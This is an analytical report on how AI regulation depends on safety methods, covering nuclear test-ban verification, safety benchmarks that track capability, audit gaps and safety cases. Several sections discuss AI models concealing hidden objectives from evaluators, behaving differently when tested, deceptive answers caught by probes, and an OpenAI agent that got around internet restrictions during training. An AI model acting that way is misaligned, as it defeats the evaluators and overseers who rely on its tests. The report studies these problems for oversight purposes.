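Researchers found better ways to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slip past each other. As a result, when the two send equally strong fast waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake usually produces stronger slow waves along the surface. Seismologists could compare the two kinds of wave, and they could rule out an explosion if the event began too deep for anyone to have drilled there.

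These advances did not quickly produce a ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb and far above the smallest explosions seismologists could detect. Talks on a complete ban resumed in 1977 but stalled after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration decided not to restart them. The administration still had doubts about verification, but it also wanted to keep testing weapons.

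In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design an international system for sharing seismic data. The group organised large trials in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, stations in more than 30 countries sent basic measurements over the weather services' telecommunications network. The later trials added full recordings and a central analysis of the data. For most of this time nobody was negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, so the group was preparing for a treaty that might never come.

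The end of the Cold War changed the politics. Negotiations began in 1994, and in September 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions. Negotiators could build on the system the experts had tried out. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and in 2006 the partly finished network detected North Korea's first test, an explosion of less than one kiloton.

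The treaty has still not entered into force, because all 44 countries on a list of states with nuclear technology have to ratify it and not all of them have. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. Some senators doubted that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing them. Some also still cited verification, even though better methods had made that objection harder to defend.

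Missing methods and missing political will each held back a complete nuclear test ban at different times. Between 1958 and 1963 the leaders of all three nuclear powers showed some willingness to accept a ban, but uncertainty about detection helped to prevent a complete one. From the 1970s the methods were increasingly adequate and political will was the main thing missing, so more research could not have produced a treaty in 1982. When political will returned in the 1990s, the earlier research let governments write a treaty backed by a tested monitoring system.

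### Which demands wait for methods

Without new research, governments can require AI companies to publish a plan, report known accidents and protect employees who raise an alarm. Where they haven't, the likely reasons are opposition, inattention or a lack of staff to enforce the rules. Political neglect can also hold up a requirement after the technical method for it exists, as it has with mandatory DNA screening.

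Other demands, like New York City's bias audits, have to wait for someone to choose among existing methods. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) goes through two checklists that governments use when buying AI and finds that experts could already check some requirements, others needed technical innovation, and others needed work with people outside computer science. A single law can easily contain all three kinds of requirement, so whether "regulation" is waiting for methods is too broad a question.

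Legal requirements depend most on new methods when they concern a fact about the model that nobody can yet measure. A legislature can ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk or have a hidden objective, but a regulator needs a way to identify such models to enforce the ban. Legislators may respond by requiring a document instead, as California did, so the missing method weakens the law without preventing it. This effect is easy to overlook because the legislature still passes an AI safety law.

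Another reason agreements between rivals depend on methods is that each side will want its own evidence that the other is complying. A government can inspect a company on its own territory and punish it for lying, but it has no such power over another nuclear state or a foreign data centre. Limits on AI training that the United States and China both had to obey would resemble the test ban in this respect, so Holtman's medical regulator would be a poor model for them.

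## Whether researchers can foresee what regulators will ask

A researcher who prepares a method for a future law has to guess what the law will require. If the guess is slightly wrong, much of the work can still be useful. For example, someone who expected compulsory tests of whether AI systems help with biological weapons could reuse much of the software and statistics if the law required tests for cyberattacks instead. But someone who expected a rule about how AI systems should combine the wishes of a whole population could reuse almost nothing if the law instead required incident reporting.

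Critch's 2020 post rates ten research areas, and legislators have since had six years to act, so it allows a rough test. In the table below, the scores are Critch's. The matches to later law are this report's own, and another reader could reasonably match some rows differently. Several rows refer to the EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Because those duties have been postponed, these rows show what legislators wanted but not yet how companies comply.

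| Research area | Critch's score out of 10 | What laws have since required | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability: holding people responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | Yearly outside audits in Illinois from 2028; independent experts whom the European Commission can appoint | Clear |
| Interpretability | 8 | EU: users of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output. No duty to examine a model's internal workings | Partial |
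| Computational social choice | 7 | Nothing specific | None yet |
| Fairness | 6 | EU: developers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias. New York City: bias audits of hiring software | Partial |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | EU: people must be able to oversee high-risk systems through suitable interfaces | Partial |
| Side-effect minimisation: keeping a system from causing harm as it pursues its goal | 4 | Nothing specific | None yet |
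| Agent foundations: the theory of what agents and decisions are | 3 | Nothing specific | None yet |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training AI systems that interact | 2 | Nothing specific | None yet |
| Preference learning | 1 | Nothing specific | None yet |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | EU, Article 15: high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure against attack | Clear |

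Legislators have at least partly taken up four of the five areas that Critch scored 6 or higher, and only one of the five he scored lower. But Critch already counted two of those four, fairness and interpretability, as existing demands in 2020, so he gets little credit for foreseeing them. Of the other three high-scoring areas, one clearly matches later legislation, one partly matches and one doesn't match.

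The scores also measured how helpful research in each area would be, not how likely legislators were to regulate it, and Critch never claimed that legislators would ignore the areas he rated low. Article 15's robustness requirement is consistent with his low score for robustness, because he expected companies to pay for that work anyway.

Critch's best prediction was about accountability, since Illinois will require the kind of outside audit he wanted. But many industries have compulsory audits, so the prediction did not require much foresight. The Illinois audit will also need little of the technical research Critch hoped for, and the demand for it came before that research had legitimised it.

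No law yet corresponds to computational social choice, but Critch was looking 10 to 30 years ahead, to between 2030 and 2050. The lack of such a law in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence about whether he was right.

The most important omission from the ten areas is capability evaluation, which EU law requires and the American state laws rely on. Critch included only topics on which groups of researchers were already publishing results, and in 2020 hardly anyone was testing language models for dangerous abilities. He foresaw the demand for public oversight but not the method legislators would choose to meet it, a mistake to which any list of existing fields is prone.

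### Demands that researchers should not meet

Daniel Filan objected that many regulatory demands will be unjust and do little for existential safety. If he is right, researchers would need more than a perfect forecast of those demands to decide what to work on. One of his examples was regulatory capture, in which established companies influence the regulator to make rules that are lenient towards them and strict towards new competitors. Another was rules written by people who know little about an activity and don't care whether its legitimate forms survive. A researcher who helps meet such demands makes bad rules easier to pass.

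Filan was particularly unhappy with Critch's praise for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Critch had written that, despite its flaws, the law was valuable because it established a bargaining position for humanity, at least in Europe, that governments could later improve. Filan replied that EU regulation serves some interests of some Europeans, just as a corporate board serves some interests of other people, and that the value of a precedent depends on the rules that follow from it. Still, he thought giving outsiders a say was probably better than leaving decisions to a company's board and employees, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased about the dangers.

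Critch answered that he valued the GDPR because it started governments deciding what companies may design their systems to reason about, not because it was typical of what governments demand. Limits on access to personal data could lead to limits on using the data to deceive or manipulate people. He defended fairness research on similar grounds, arguing that people fight less when things are fairer. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should work on legitimate demands without assuming that every demand for accountability is legitimate.

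This agreement makes preparation harder, because researchers have to predict which demands will arise and also judge which deserve to succeed. Critch's defence of the GDPR also depends on a first law being easy to improve, but some laws are written to prevent that. A federal AI law that overrides stricter state laws and lets no agency update its requirements could remain unchanged for years.

### When developers write the demand

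If published methods change what legislators believe is possible, the people who supply those methods may be able to decide what the law requires. A developer that already runs a test can support a law requiring it, then comply at no extra cost while its competitors still have to adopt the test.

This has happened to some extent. California's SB 53 built on the companies' own safety frameworks. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, relaying an October 2026 Politico report, notes that Anthropic's draft federal bill mirrors language in SB 53.

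Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this excludes harms such as AI-powered fraud.

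Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect its business. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects auditors under such a law to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

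Bullock was kinder to the draft as a whole. In remarks that appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he calls it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers have proposed. He thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, since auditors would work with a developer continuously and have better access to information. He considers it weaker mainly because it gives officials little power to write rules or order an emergency shutdown. He argues that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit those powers if they feared that a president would use them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this. Besides making it suspend two models, the Trump administration had barred it from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

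After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company would revise its draft bill to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes his statement but finds the response unsatisfactory.

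OpenAI's September endorsement of the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions can be read in the same two ways. The company may have broken with those that resist outside checks, as Critch hoped, or it may have endorsed the part of the bill that was easiest for it to accept. Support for audits is weak evidence of goodwill when a company has already promised to let evaluators in, and support for a duty that it doesn't yet meet, or for a regulator that could reject its chosen auditor, would be stronger.

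The disagreement about motives matters less to a researcher than who decides whether an audit is good enough. If auditors certify themselves and compete on price, they have little reason to buy a better test, so researchers could correctly predict compulsory audits and still find no market for their work. According to Fathom (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would license competing verifiers and let the government revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. The risk of losing a licence would give verifiers a reason to pay for better methods.

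Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, is itself a kind of supplier, because it developed the model it wants legislators to adopt. However, it also asked for more than the bill offered, including government powers to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Groups other than developers can also shape a demand by having a proposal ready.

### Safety tests that a bigger model passes anyway

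Researchers can also influence what regulators ask for by choosing how to measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety benchmarks, or standard tests, measure general capability instead. The title refers to presenting improvements in general capability as progress in safety.

They first gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, found using a statistical technique called principal component analysis, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models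 tend to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; researchers use it to study the supervision of very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
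| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |

The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four safety benchmarks followed capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark did. If a law required a good score on one of them, a developer could comply by training a larger model, which it already planned to do. Legislators would think the law had made AI safer, and developers would have no reason to object to it.

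When the correlation is high, the market will probably supply the property without a law or safety research. The property can still be valuable, since a more accurate medical assistant, for example, will harm fewer patients. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

Later work suggests that the problem has persisted. BBQ is a benchmark of questions about social stereotypes. In one version the text doesn't contain the answer and the model should say so, while in the other the model only has to read carefully. Ren and colleagues found a 76.8% correlation between scores on the second version and capability, and criticised Google DeepMind for reporting those scores as a safety result. Two years later, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ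 agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result developers report when they release a commercial model.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently. This may be because researchers mean different things by words like "bias". If so, a law that let developers choose any recognised benchmark would also let them choose the meaning that suited their models.

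A benchmark's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which tests whether a model can judge if records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The benchmark's main measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its verdicts would be right because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690, which beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

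Models' scores on a general knowledge test had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1, but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records they judged correctly. Wang and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they ran each model only once. Those limitations don't affect the arithmetic about the program, which shows that someone who chose F1 for a regulation could reward a model that exercised no judgement.

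Legislators cannot avoid this influence by choosing a neutral test, because none exists. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks are normative, since they assess potential harm rather than performance at a task. The same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. If legislators leave that decision to the benchmark's designers, the designers will determine part of what the law requires.

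### Methods that several demands share

Some demands are easy to foresee a year or two ahead because legislatures copy one another. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Utah state representative Doug Fiefia will reintroduce a bill requiring published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. California's SB 53 already contains all three requirements.

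Many other requirements are possible. Crowell & Moring expect proposals for shutdown mechanisms and bans on superintelligence, as well as proposals on civil rights and workers' welfare. Congress may also let states add stricter requirements, as Representative Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would. The original bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

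A researcher can respond by preferring methods that would be useful under many of these laws. The table below illustrates this with made-up probabilities. A rating of 2 means a method would be essential to meeting the demand, 1 means it would help, and 0 means it would contribute little. "Secure access" means tools that let outsiders test a model but not copy it.

| Method | Yearly outside audits (80% likely) | Power to block a dangerous model (50%) | Compulsory shutdown switch (30%) | Treaty limiting the size of training runs (10%) | Expected usefulness |
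|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Secure access for evaluators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Proofs of how much computing a developer used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The last column is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by the probability of its demand. For capability evaluations, this is 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.9.

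The ranking would be the same even if the researcher had mistakenly swapped the probabilities of audits and shutdown switches. The totals would then be 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 0.2. The main advantage of shared methods is that nobody has to know which law will pass.

But the table treats every demand as equally worth meeting, which is the assumption Filan attacked. If the treaty would do 20 times as much good as any of the other measures, proofs of computing would rise from 0.2 to 4.0 and secure access from 2.5 to 4.4, while capability evaluations would stay at 2.9. A demand that would do harm should count as negative, and a method that mainly served it would be worth avoiding no matter how likely the law was.

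The researcher also has to ask who else would do the work. Many companies and government institutes already develop capability evaluations, so one more person may add little. But hardly any company will pay for a way to prove facts about its training runs to a foreign government. The most widely shared method would be one that made models more accurate, and companies will build that without help from safety researchers.

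## How ready the methods are for what the laws now ask

Before a regulator can rely on a published safety method, other people have to get the same result without the original team's help. Someone then has to write a protocol that a stranger could follow, and either a standards body has to adopt it or auditors have to accept it as evidence. The ratio New York City uses to check hiring software for bias has reached this last step, because the city's rules require auditors to calculate it. Few methods for catastrophic risks have reached it.

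### What Article 55 leaves open

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026) point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that the article gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should involve. Developers have to decide that for themselves while evaluators still disagree about good practice, and the European standards that might settle it are late. In the US, NIST's voluntary framework likewise calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools but doesn't define how much evaluation is sufficient. El Filali and Bedar think regulators have deliberately avoided detailed rules because they would soon be out of date.

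The omission matters because two competent testers can get different scores from the same model. In a multiple-choice test, one tester may ask the model to write its answer, while another compares the probabilities the model gives to "A", "B" and so on. The second approach takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it can favour models that suit the format. Even the spacing of the text can shift some models' scores a lot. An AI agent's result also depends on the files and tools it starts with. If the instructions leave out the name of a file that the grading program later looks for, the test partly measures whether the agent can guess that name.

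Someone who wants to repeat an evaluation therefore needs all these settings as well as the score. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists four outside organisations that regularly test frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers: the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. The UK institute tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. Capability evaluations have thus reached the second step, independent repetition. Individual organisations have written their own protocols, but there is no common protocol that a regulator could cite.

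### What the public benchmarks test

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, August 2025) measured how well public benchmarks match the EU's code of practice. It covered six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. More than half came from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and most of the rest from BBQ, the benchmark about social stereotypes.

The code lists 13 capabilities that evaluators should consider, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine tendencies, such as seeking power. Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label every question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested. To check the labels, experts labelled 597 of the questions. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers then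 grouped the labels under the code's four main risks.

| Risk in the EU code | Questions that bear on it | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

The figure for manipulation greatly overstates how well the questions test for it. Most of it comes from questions labelled as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as fact. Gemini gave that label to tens of thousands of ordinary exam questions, because a wrong answer is a false statement. A regulator can learn very little about whether a model would manipulate anyone from its score on a history exam. The totals also count some questions more than once, since a question can have several labels.

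Of the 844 questions counted under loss of control, 813 concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories. Only 31 of the nearly 195,000 questions in total concern other aspects of loss of control. None of the six benchmarks tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research.

However, the choice of benchmarks exaggerates the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and the specialised, often confidential evaluations that groups like METR and Apollo run. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported results from a set of biology tests called SecureBio, which was not among the six benchmarks. The study therefore shows that a regulator with only the commonly published scores would learn almost nothing about three of the four risks, not that nobody tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The confidential evaluations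 may be much better tests, but they are less ready for use in law because outsiders can't repeat them.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. El Filali and Bedar say this happened to MMLU, once the standard test of professional knowledge. They say that early benchmarks drove progress for years, but new ones may last only months. They cite Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, a test made from real software bugs. Press thinks a benchmark is already useless if the top model scores 80% at launch, and that the top score should start between 0.1% and 10%.

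Tests of dangerous abilities can't measure how far a model's abilities extend beyond the hardest tasks they include. METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If the longest tasks in such a suite take a person ten hours and a model completes nearly all of them, the evaluator knows that the model can do ten-hour tasks but can't tell whether it could also do tasks that take a month. Anthropic's quick biology tests reached a similar limit when its models began to pass most of them.

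Someone therefore has to keep replacing the tests. If a statute named a benchmark and a maximum score, every new model, including harmless ones, would soon exceed it. Article 55 avoids this by referring to the state of the art, but it does not define what that is.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A single success shows that a model can break into a test network and retrieve a hidden file, but repeated failures are weaker evidence that it can't. If the model fails in 300 independent attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%, though only for attempts of that kind. A criminal with better tools or more patience might get more out of the same model.

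This is still a useful limit, and evaluators can improve it by trying harder. With a hidden objective, however, the model itself may work against the test, and models do sometimes behave differently when tested. Seth and Sankarapu explain that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as one that never had it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the evidence. Suppose that before testing, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The test never raises a false alarm. It catches 90% of the models that have a hidden objective and don't conceal it, but none of those that do conceal it. The table gives the chance that a model that passes the test has a hidden objective.

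| Share of models with hidden objectives that conceal them | After one clean test | After any number of clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | Falls towards zero |
| Half | 5.8% | Never below 5.3% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If models with hidden objectives never conceal them during testing, a few more clean tests make a hidden objective very unlikely. If half of such models conceal their objectives, the first clean test removes most of the doubt that testing can remove, and a thousand more would hardly change the estimate. Nobody knows how often such models conceal their objectives. A developer's report that its model passed thousands of tests is therefore not much better evidence than a report of a few, unless the developer can also show that the model was unable to hide its objective.

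### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to find out how many laws and policies depend on evidence that outsiders can't check. In May 2026 they published ratings of 21 governance instruments, which range from statutes to voluntary codes and the companies' own frameworks. Their ratings use a five-level scale of access:

- A tester can put questions to a model and see its answers.
- The tester also gets documents, such as a summary of the training data.
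- The tester can see some of the model's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement.
- The tester has the full weights, the training data and access to the training process.
- A government inspects the system using its legal powers.

For each instrument, they estimated the level of access testers would need to produce the evidence it accepts, and compared it with the level independent testers routinely have. They call the difference the "audit gap". Green means there is no gap, amber means a special access arrangement could close it, and red means testers do not yet have the necessary access on any scale.

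Article 55 and fifteen other instruments received amber ratings. Three received red: California's SB 53, the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify scheme did best, with a rating between green and amber. Companies in the scheme run tests for bias, robustness and similar properties and fill in a questionnaire, and other people can repeat the tests without seeing inside the model.

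The difference between Article 55 and SB 53 depends heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu list the model's behaviour and the developer's documents as the accepted evidence for both. They rate SB 53 red because they think a meaningful report on catastrophic risk assumes that the developer can rule out hidden objectives and loss of control. But the law requires a developer to publish its assessment, and their summary of its explicit requirements includes no duty to prove that these risks are absent. They accept that a developer can comply with SB 53 while the gap remains, so the red rating is a warning against reading a published assessment as proof of safety.

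The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Deciding what access an independent tester should have is partly a value judgement, and reasonable people could rate some instruments differently. It checks only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal texts, though those four include Article 55 and SB 53. Its claim that the gap is growing rests on an argument about incentives and recent events, because it has no measurements over time. It also acknowledges that legislators may have chosen to regulate processes because complete verification is impossible. Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, which works on interpretability, so they have an interest in regulators wanting more of it.

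None of this affects their central point about concealment, which follows from the logic of testing rather than from the ratings in the table.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a hidden objective even if its answers can't. The simplest tool for examining that activity is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in it. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

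Whether the probe is accurate enough for a regulator depends on how common deception is. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch at least 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A developer could use it to decide which answers to investigate, but a regulator could not treat an alarm as proof of deception.

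Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a blind exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to the data, but the difference in data access makes it hard to say how much the tools contributed. Seth and Sankarapu read this and later work, including Anthropic's January 2026 demonstration of catching an overt saboteur, as evidence that the approach can work for narrow claims when a developer cooperates. In all these cases the researchers had access that independent testers don't get under current law.

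Other results are discouraging. Sparse autoencoders, the technique behind the Golden Gate Bridge discovery, are meant to break a model's activity down into recognisable concepts. In several studies they did worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and researchers at Google DeepMind have moved away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model. The main difficulty is that models represent more concepts than they have separate places to store, so a single part of the network can respond to several unrelated things.

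Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial. The developer would make a narrow claim, for example that its model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons. It would then supply three pieces of evidence beyond the refusal rate:

1. A linear probe that recognises the requests the model should refuse. Given one such request and one harmless request, it should rank them correctly at least 95% of the time.
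2. An experiment that disables the parts of the model thought to cause refusals, to see whether it then refuses less often.
3. A comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and wasn't there before.

An independent tester would repeat all three inside a sealed computing environment that protects the weights, and would publish the results even if the evidence failed. The trial is practical today for models with roughly 7 to 70 billion weights. Seth and Sankarapu call the full version "aspirational" for models with more than 405 billion.

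Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that a probe can work every time without having found what makes the model refuse, so regulators might replace weak evidence about behaviour with weak evidence that only looks more scientific. A developer could also train a model to produce a pattern that satisfies the probe. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder but not impossible. If the trial failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims. They would also change their minds about the need for internal evidence if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without it.

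The claim in their example is about refusals, which a tester can partly check from outside. Interpretability has produced published results but little more for testing the claim that a model has no hidden objective at all, so it remains at the first step for that claim.

### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and other work on its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

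The proposal matters because most existing duties begin only when a company releases a model, and OpenAI's agents had caused harm before release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines as covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and have a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects a serious problem. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, either inside the company or by customers.

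OpenAI resumed training with tighter security and no internet access on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

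An argument based on containment partly avoids the problem of hidden objectives, because it can succeed even if the model has one, provided that the model can't act on it. OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on security and isolation. Security experts can also look for holes in a network without the model's cooperation, and they keep finding them. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This is good evidence that outside checks work, but it is also a reason to doubt any claim that no holes remain. Containment also protects less once a company releases a model to customers, because they want it to use the internet.

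Safety cases in other industries rely on conditions that AI developers lack. An aircraft maker designs a control system to a specification, analyses how each part can fail and then mostly leaves the design alone. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that AI developers discover a model's abilities after training it and often have no correct answers to judge it against. Developers may have to argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, even though nobody may ever have certified those as safe. When a company builds on another firm's model, that firm may later change the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues offer reusable templates for these problems, but their example is a system that helps a government assess bids for contracts, which is very different from a model that might sabotage its developer.

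There is no agreement yet on how strong a safety case must be. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the whole debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". Templates and sketches exist, and a company has now made some use of safety cases internally, but a regulator couldn't tell from these whether a particular argument was good enough.

### Who will do the audits

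Illinois needs auditors by 2028. The first part of their job is to check a company's records against its framework, which is fairly conventional work that published standards can help with. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Act, draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

Judging whether the safeguards work takes scarcer skills. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, so these experts evidently don't think adequate ones exist. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells evaluations and audits to AI companies and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations.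 RAND, which employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because much of the expertise belongs to firms that already work for the developers. A firm that earns much of its income by testing a developer's models may not be able to audit that developer, depending on how officials interpret Illinois's ban on financial interests.

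OpenAI's recent agreements give some idea of what a deeper assessment takes. On 16 November it signed up four outside assessors, METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
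- Strong tests do not provoke it to do so.
- It has not tried to do so while employees were using it.
- If it did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

The last claim supports the others. If a model can't conceal its reasoning, a clean record is much stronger evidence, as in the first row of the table on hidden objectives.

Six people for four months is two person-years of work. If the other three assessors sent teams of the same size for as long, assessing one developer would take eight person-years, and assessing ten developers every year would take about 80 people working full time. That is a lot of people for a field with a handful of specialist organisations, most of them in the United States and Britain, though few for an accounting firm. Meeting the legal minimum in Illinois will probably take much less work.

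Apollo's independence has limits too. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI agreed to these terms voluntarily, whereas an auditor in Illinois will have a legal right to the materials it reasonably needs.

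States are starting to prepare for the shortage of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing them, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could give auditors a common protocol before the first Illinois audits, though the companies being audited would have helped write it.

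### Useful law with the methods that exist

A supporter of regulation can reply that most of this is irrelevant, because governments can pass useful laws without proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu partly agree. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness within stated limits and the presence of a capability. Regulators in other fields also rely on documented risk management and incident reports without expecting certainty.

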